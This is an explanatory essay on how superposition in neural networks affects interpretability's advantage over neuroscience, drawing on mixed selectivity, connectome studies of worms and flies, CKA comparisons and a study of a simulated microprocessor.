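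Attention remains the hardest part to explain. An attention head sets how much one token takes from another by multiplying the two tokens' streams together through its weights. The result is a sum over pairs of neuron contributions, one from each token, and with 458,752 neurons per token there can be up to 210 billion pairs. A researcher can calculate any of them exactly. But this step applies no nonlinearity to separate coordinates of the streams, so attention has nothing that corresponds to an MLP neuron. The circuits of Arora and colleagues and the groups of Shilov and colleagues leave attention running without explaining it. To describe what a head is matching, a researcher still has to find feature directions in the stream.

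## How much of the advantage over biology remains

The observability advantage is relative to brains, so superposition reduces it only if neuroscientists don't face the same problem. If they also have to infer variables from mixed neurons, and have worse data, a network could be much harder to understand than one would expect from perfect recordings but still easier to understand than a brain.

### Mixed neurons in the brain

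Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to several variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and task switching, responded to mixtures of aspects of the task. The researchers could decode each aspect from the whole group of neurons, even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it.

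Mixed selectivity is not the same as superposition. In the nonlinear kind, which interests neuroscientists most, a neuron's response to two variables together differs from the sum of its responses to each. Suppose an animal must press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on, and let a and b be 1 when their lights are on and 0 when they are off. No weighted sum of a and b can separate the cases where the animal should press from those where it should not. But if a third neuron is active only when both lights are on, its activity is ab, and the sum

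a + b − 2ab

is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. This circuit has three neurons for two variables, so it is not in superposition, and a recording of all three leaves nothing ambiguous.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed selectivity in brains as one reason to assume that brains use superposition. Mixed selectivity is weak evidence for this, for the same reason that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition in networks.

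It is also unclear how common mixed neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared two numbers, some of their prefrontal neurons responded only to number or only to the decision, and others responded to combinations.

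A brain can also spread one variable over many neurons, which is called a population code. The fruit fly's motion-detecting T4 cells come in four subtypes, each responding most strongly to motion in a different direction. Something moving diagonally should excite two subtypes, and no single cell's activity gives the direction.

Vision also provides evidence on the other side. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a sparse code to small patches of natural photographs. The entries it learned were short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that excite neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. Sparse autoencoders use the same idea, but in this model the image takes the place of the activations h, and the neurons' activities are the feature strengths f. The human first visual area has plenty of neurons for such a code, some 150 million compared with about a million fibres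 in an optic nerve. If the model is right, a researcher recording from this area gets the sparse code directly, without training a dictionary.

Concept cells are neurons that seem to have one meaning. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that single neurons in epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, responded to one person or landmark in very different pictures. One responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. But researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures. A neuron that responds to one person in a hundred could seem to respond to only one person in a test with a hundred faces, yet respond to about ten of the thousand people the patient might recognise. A researcher studying an artificial network can test a neuron on millions of inputs and find these additional responses.

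Liu and colleagues accept that evidence from visual neuroscience partly contradicts their assumption. Neurons in different individuals, and even different species, respond to similar things, which suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons.

### Recording only some of the neurons

A neuroscientist who does face superposition has to decode the features from a sample of the neurons. In the example of three features stored in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, a decoder with recordings of both neurons can recover the strengths of any two active features. With only the first neuron recorded, B alone at strength 1 and C alone at strength 1 both produce a reading of −1/2, so the decoder can't always tell which feature is active even when only one is.

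In a larger system, the damage is gradual. The table uses the earlier example of a million features with random directions in 4,096 neurons, 50 of them active at strength 1. A feature counts as present when its plain readout exceeds 0.5.

| Neurons recorded | Standard deviation of the interference | False alarms among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 0.22 | 12,000 |
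| 410 | 0.35 | 76,000 |

A better decoder helps only if enough neurons are recorded. By the earlier estimates, sparse optimisation needs between 500 and 1,000 dimensions here, so 1,024 neurons might be enough but 410 would not. Real neurons are also noisy. If the noise is independent across neurons, recording a tenth of them makes the noise in the readout about 3.2 times larger relative to the signal, which is also how much the interference grows.

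These limits depend on how many neurons the researcher records, not on their share of the total. If a brain area spread the same million features at random over ten million neurons, then, leaving noise aside, recording 1,024 of them would reveal as much as recording 1,024 out of 4,096. If each feature instead had its own neuron, the share would matter, and recording 1% of the neurons would miss 99% of the features. Mixing therefore makes a partial recording more representative, though harder to read.

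All of this assumes that the researcher knows the feature directions. A neuroscientist would have to infer them from the same partial and noisy recordings.

### Comparing networks with brains directly

One way around this might be to understand an artificial network first and then look for the same features in a brain. Researchers often show the same pictures to both and measure how similar the two sets of activity are. Some measures, such as representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare which pictures produce similar activity in each system. Another uses linear regression to predict one system's activity from the other's.

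Liu and colleagues warned in April 2026 that superposition distorts these comparisons. They proved that the scores depend on how each system arranges its features as well as on which features it has. For example, suppose that two systems store the same four features, a, b, c and d, in two neurons each, and that the features vary independently and by equal amounts:

system 1: a − b and c − d

system 2: a − c and b − d

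Linear CKA gives a perfect match a score of 1, but these two systems score only 0.5. Two systems with three neurons each, one feature per neuron and only two of the three features in common, score 0.67. The second pair has less in common but scores higher because neither of its systems compresses its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. They also showed that when two systems store the same n features in random, unrelated arrangements across m neurons each, the expected score is about m/(m + n). Two such systems with 1,000 shared features and 100 neurons each would score about 0.09.

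A low score between a network and a brain therefore doesn't show that they represent different things. Researchers have found that larger networks match brains better, but this may be because those networks compress their features less, rather than because their features are more brain-like.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing networks by their autoencoder latents instead of their activations. In two families of image networks, most pairs matched better this way. But the team had trained the autoencoders so that each network's latents also reconstructed the other network's activations, which favours that result. They did not test recordings from brains, and nobody knows whether autoencoders trained on such recordings would be good enough for this comparison.

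### What wiring diagrams have added

Biologists' access to nervous systems has improved a great deal, and their experience gives some idea of how much understanding better access brings. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. Twenty-five years later, in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) still judged that a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

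Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested what the wiring diagram could predict. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light while recording the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a reliable response under a strict statistical test. Many directly connected pairs showed no effect.

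Randi and colleagues then simulated the worm from its wiring diagram and compared the results with their measurements. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the simulation predicted response size less accurately than using the average for every pair would have. Agreement remained poor even after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements.

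Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, neurons' responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. In a transformer, by contrast, every influence of one neuron on another passes through weights in the model's file.

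The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did, so the extra access was useful. But the atlas came from at most 75 hours of recording, which at ten snapshots a second would give fewer than 3 million activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer transformer.

A connectome also lacks the internal settings of each neuron. Suppose two neurons, each with activity 0 or 1, connect with equal strength to a third, which fires when the sum of their activities exceeds a threshold. With the same wiring, the third neuron fires if either input is active when the threshold is 0.5, but only if both are active when it is 1.5. In an artificial network the threshold is one of the constants in the file, but in a brain researchers have to measure it. The problem is worse when many combinations of settings produce the same normal behaviour. *Neuromodulation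 supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons with very different settings can behave alike in isolation and still respond unpredictably to the same disturbance.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with a simulated "teacher" network standing for the brain and a "student" with the same connections but unknown neuron settings. A student trained on the teacher's task often did not reproduce the teacher's activity. According to the summary of their van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons could be enough to fix this. Their theory indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

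The best result from a connectome so far is for the fly's visual system. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared settings, so only 734 numbers were unknown. The researchers set these by training the model to detect motion in videos, without any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and which cells detect motion.

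Without training on the task, the model had the right wiring but random settings. It still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark, but it predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly. Even with both the wiring and the task, different versions of the model sometimes made different predictions. In some of the 50 versions, the T4 cells that should detect upward motion detected downward motion, and two of the cell types feeding them had swapped their preferences for light and dark. The average error on the task was only 0.4% higher for these versions. Choosing the versions with the correct T4 direction also gave the right preferences for the two input types, so those preferences did not have to be measured separately.

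Lappalainen and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know connection strengths. They built artificial networks for recognising digits and tried to predict each neuron's activity from the task and the wiring. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.38 when 80% of possible connections existed and 0.85 when only 10% did. With noisy estimates of the connection strengths as well, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This supports Olah's claim that having the weights is a large advantage over having only the wiring.

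The 2026 results are more modest. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates the fly larva's wiring with no fitted settings. Rewired versions that kept only coarse statistics, such as the number and strength of each neuron's connections, amplified signals about as much as the original, but the exact wiring affected where inputs travelled. The study also withdrew two of its own findings about where functions were located because they failed comparisons with the rewired versions. *ApproxBrain* (2026) compares the search for minimal circuits in connectomes with circuit discovery in artificial networks, and notes that both must handle components that seem unimportant individually but are necessary together, much like the six neurons that promote vowels after "an".

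The largest map of both activity and wiring in a mammal is the MICrONS consortium's dataset, published in 2025. It covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with recordings from around 75,000 neurons, roughly a thousandth of those in a mouse's brain, and a reconstruction of some half a billion synapses. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* reports that the data researchers have used for modelling include nearly 12,000 neurons with both activity and wiring. Artificial networks that started from this wiring did better on decision tasks than networks without it. This suggests that the wiring is useful, but it does not show which variables the mouse's neurons represent.

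### Full access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a chip. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors in its main circuit. They had the full wiring diagram, along with the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which came to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall stood in for an animal's behaviours. They applied standard methods from neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

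| Analysis | Result | How the chip really works |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | All the transistors are physically the same type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | Transistors carry out simple steps such as adding bits, and none is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
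| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | No influence of the accumulator on the other registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does influence them |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but neither explains how the chip computes |

(Registers are small stores that hold one byte each, and the accumulator is the one that holds the results of arithmetic.)

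Superposition did not cause these failures. A circuit that adds two bits has separate wires for the inputs, the sum and the carried digit, and each wire is either on or off. A byte takes eight wires, one per bit. Anyone with the chip's design could read every register directly from the recording, without needing a dictionary or correcting for interference.

A register has no fixed meaning in the game. The program might use it to hold a player's position at one moment and part of the score at the next. A researcher who looked for the "score" register would find one that seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The confusion comes from reuse over time, and someone who followed the program could resolve it completely. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program. On this analogy, understanding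 either one requires working out which variable each location holds.

Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling the program would have helped, because they could have made the chip repeat one operation and then disabled transistors. Knowing that chips contain adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for one. Their simulation could in principle have run other code, but they limited themselves to the games because neuroscientists cannot give a brain a simpler program. Interpretability researchers do not have this restriction and regularly choose inputs that isolate one behaviour.

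Jonas and Kording's study of a chip is good evidence that complete recordings do not explain a system, even when every variable has its own wire. Even with a perfect dictionary of a language model's features, researchers would therefore still have to work out how the features combine. The study is weaker evidence about how hard networks are to understand, because the chip, unlike the inside of a language model, was designed by a small team as a hierarchy of modules. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising from processors to brains.

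### Olah's list, item by item

Superposition does not affect all of Olah's advantages in the same way:

| Advantage | Effect of superposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every neuron on any number of inputs | Untouched | Decoding and dictionary training need complete, noiseless recordings more than reading single neurons does |
| Having the weights as well as the wiring | Depends on finding features first | Weights connect neurons, and even with correct directions some connections between features are only interference |
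| Having fewer distinct neurons because of weight-tying | Weakened | A short list of neurons can still hold a long list of features |
| Optimising an input to excite a chosen neuron | Depends on finding features first | The method works just as well on a direction, but somebody has to supply the direction |
| Silencing neurons and editing connections | Weakened | Changing one neuron alters every feature that it helps to represent, although a researcher can edit any proposed direction instead |
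| Studying the same specimen as everyone else | Untouched | Laboratories can share a model, its dictionaries and their tests of them |
| Harming no animals | Untouched | It doesn't depend on how the network stores information |

Weight-tying has also become less helpful for a reason unrelated to superposition. Image networks have many copies of each neuron, which respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture, so researchers need to study only one copy. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, but the neurons within a layer are not copies of one another, so weight-tying doesn't reduce the number of neurons to study.

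The advantages over biology that depend on finding features still hold. Neuroscientists have tried to optimise pictures for real neurons using an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah points out that these pictures may include things that excite the stand-in but have no effect on the real neuron. Once network researchers have a candidate direction, they can optimise for it directly, without a stand-in.

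These judgments assume that superposition is common. If Cammarata is right about neurons in feed-forward blocks, most of Olah's list applies to those neurons largely as written, and superposition matters mainly in the residual stream and attention.

### Whether the head start survives

One could argue that superposition removes the head start where it matters, because recording was never the hardest part, and neuroscience and interpretability now both have to discover variables that nobody can measure directly. Brains may even make this easier. The LessWrong post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that because activity uses energy, a brain's computations should stay concentrated in space and time, and that the rough specialisation of brain regions gives researchers an idea of what the neurons there do. Biological neurons also come in types, while a transformer's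 neurons have no comparable labels. Lappalainen and colleagues needed the 64 types in the fly's visual system to reduce their model to 734 unknowns.

The other interpretation is that superposition lowers the amount anyone can learn about a network but leaves the comparison with brains much as it was. Olah's remark at Cosyne, that people who cannot work out language models probably cannot work out brains either, fits this interpretation. To find feature directions, a neuroscientist needs many recordings, complete ones if possible, and a way to test the result by changing one direction and nothing else. Network researchers have all of these. They have also met a demanding standard at least once. Jonas and Kording mention the idea that someone understands part of a system when they can replace it with a synthetic version, and Olah's list cites 2021 work in which Cammarata and colleagues rewrote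 a large part of an image network from scratch and put their version into the model.

For the comparison with biology, the evidence supports the second interpretation. Neuroscientists also have to deal with missing neurons, noise, unknown thresholds and chemical signals, and superposition removes none of these difficulties. The argument would be weaker if brains had so much less superposition than networks that neuroscientists could skip the inference altogether. Concept cells and the fly's motion detectors make this plausible for some circuits, but the prefrontal recordings make it unlikely for the whole brain.

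However, the comparison with a brain holds only for systems of similar size and range, and being easier to understand than a brain is a low standard. Llama 3.1 8B has ten times as many neurons as the model of the fly's visual system, and about 8 billion parameters compared with that model's 734 unknowns. The fly's circuit also has a known function, detecting motion, while a language model has to continue almost any text. Biologists can therefore explain how a fly detects motion better than anyone can explain most of what a language model does, even though they have much less access.
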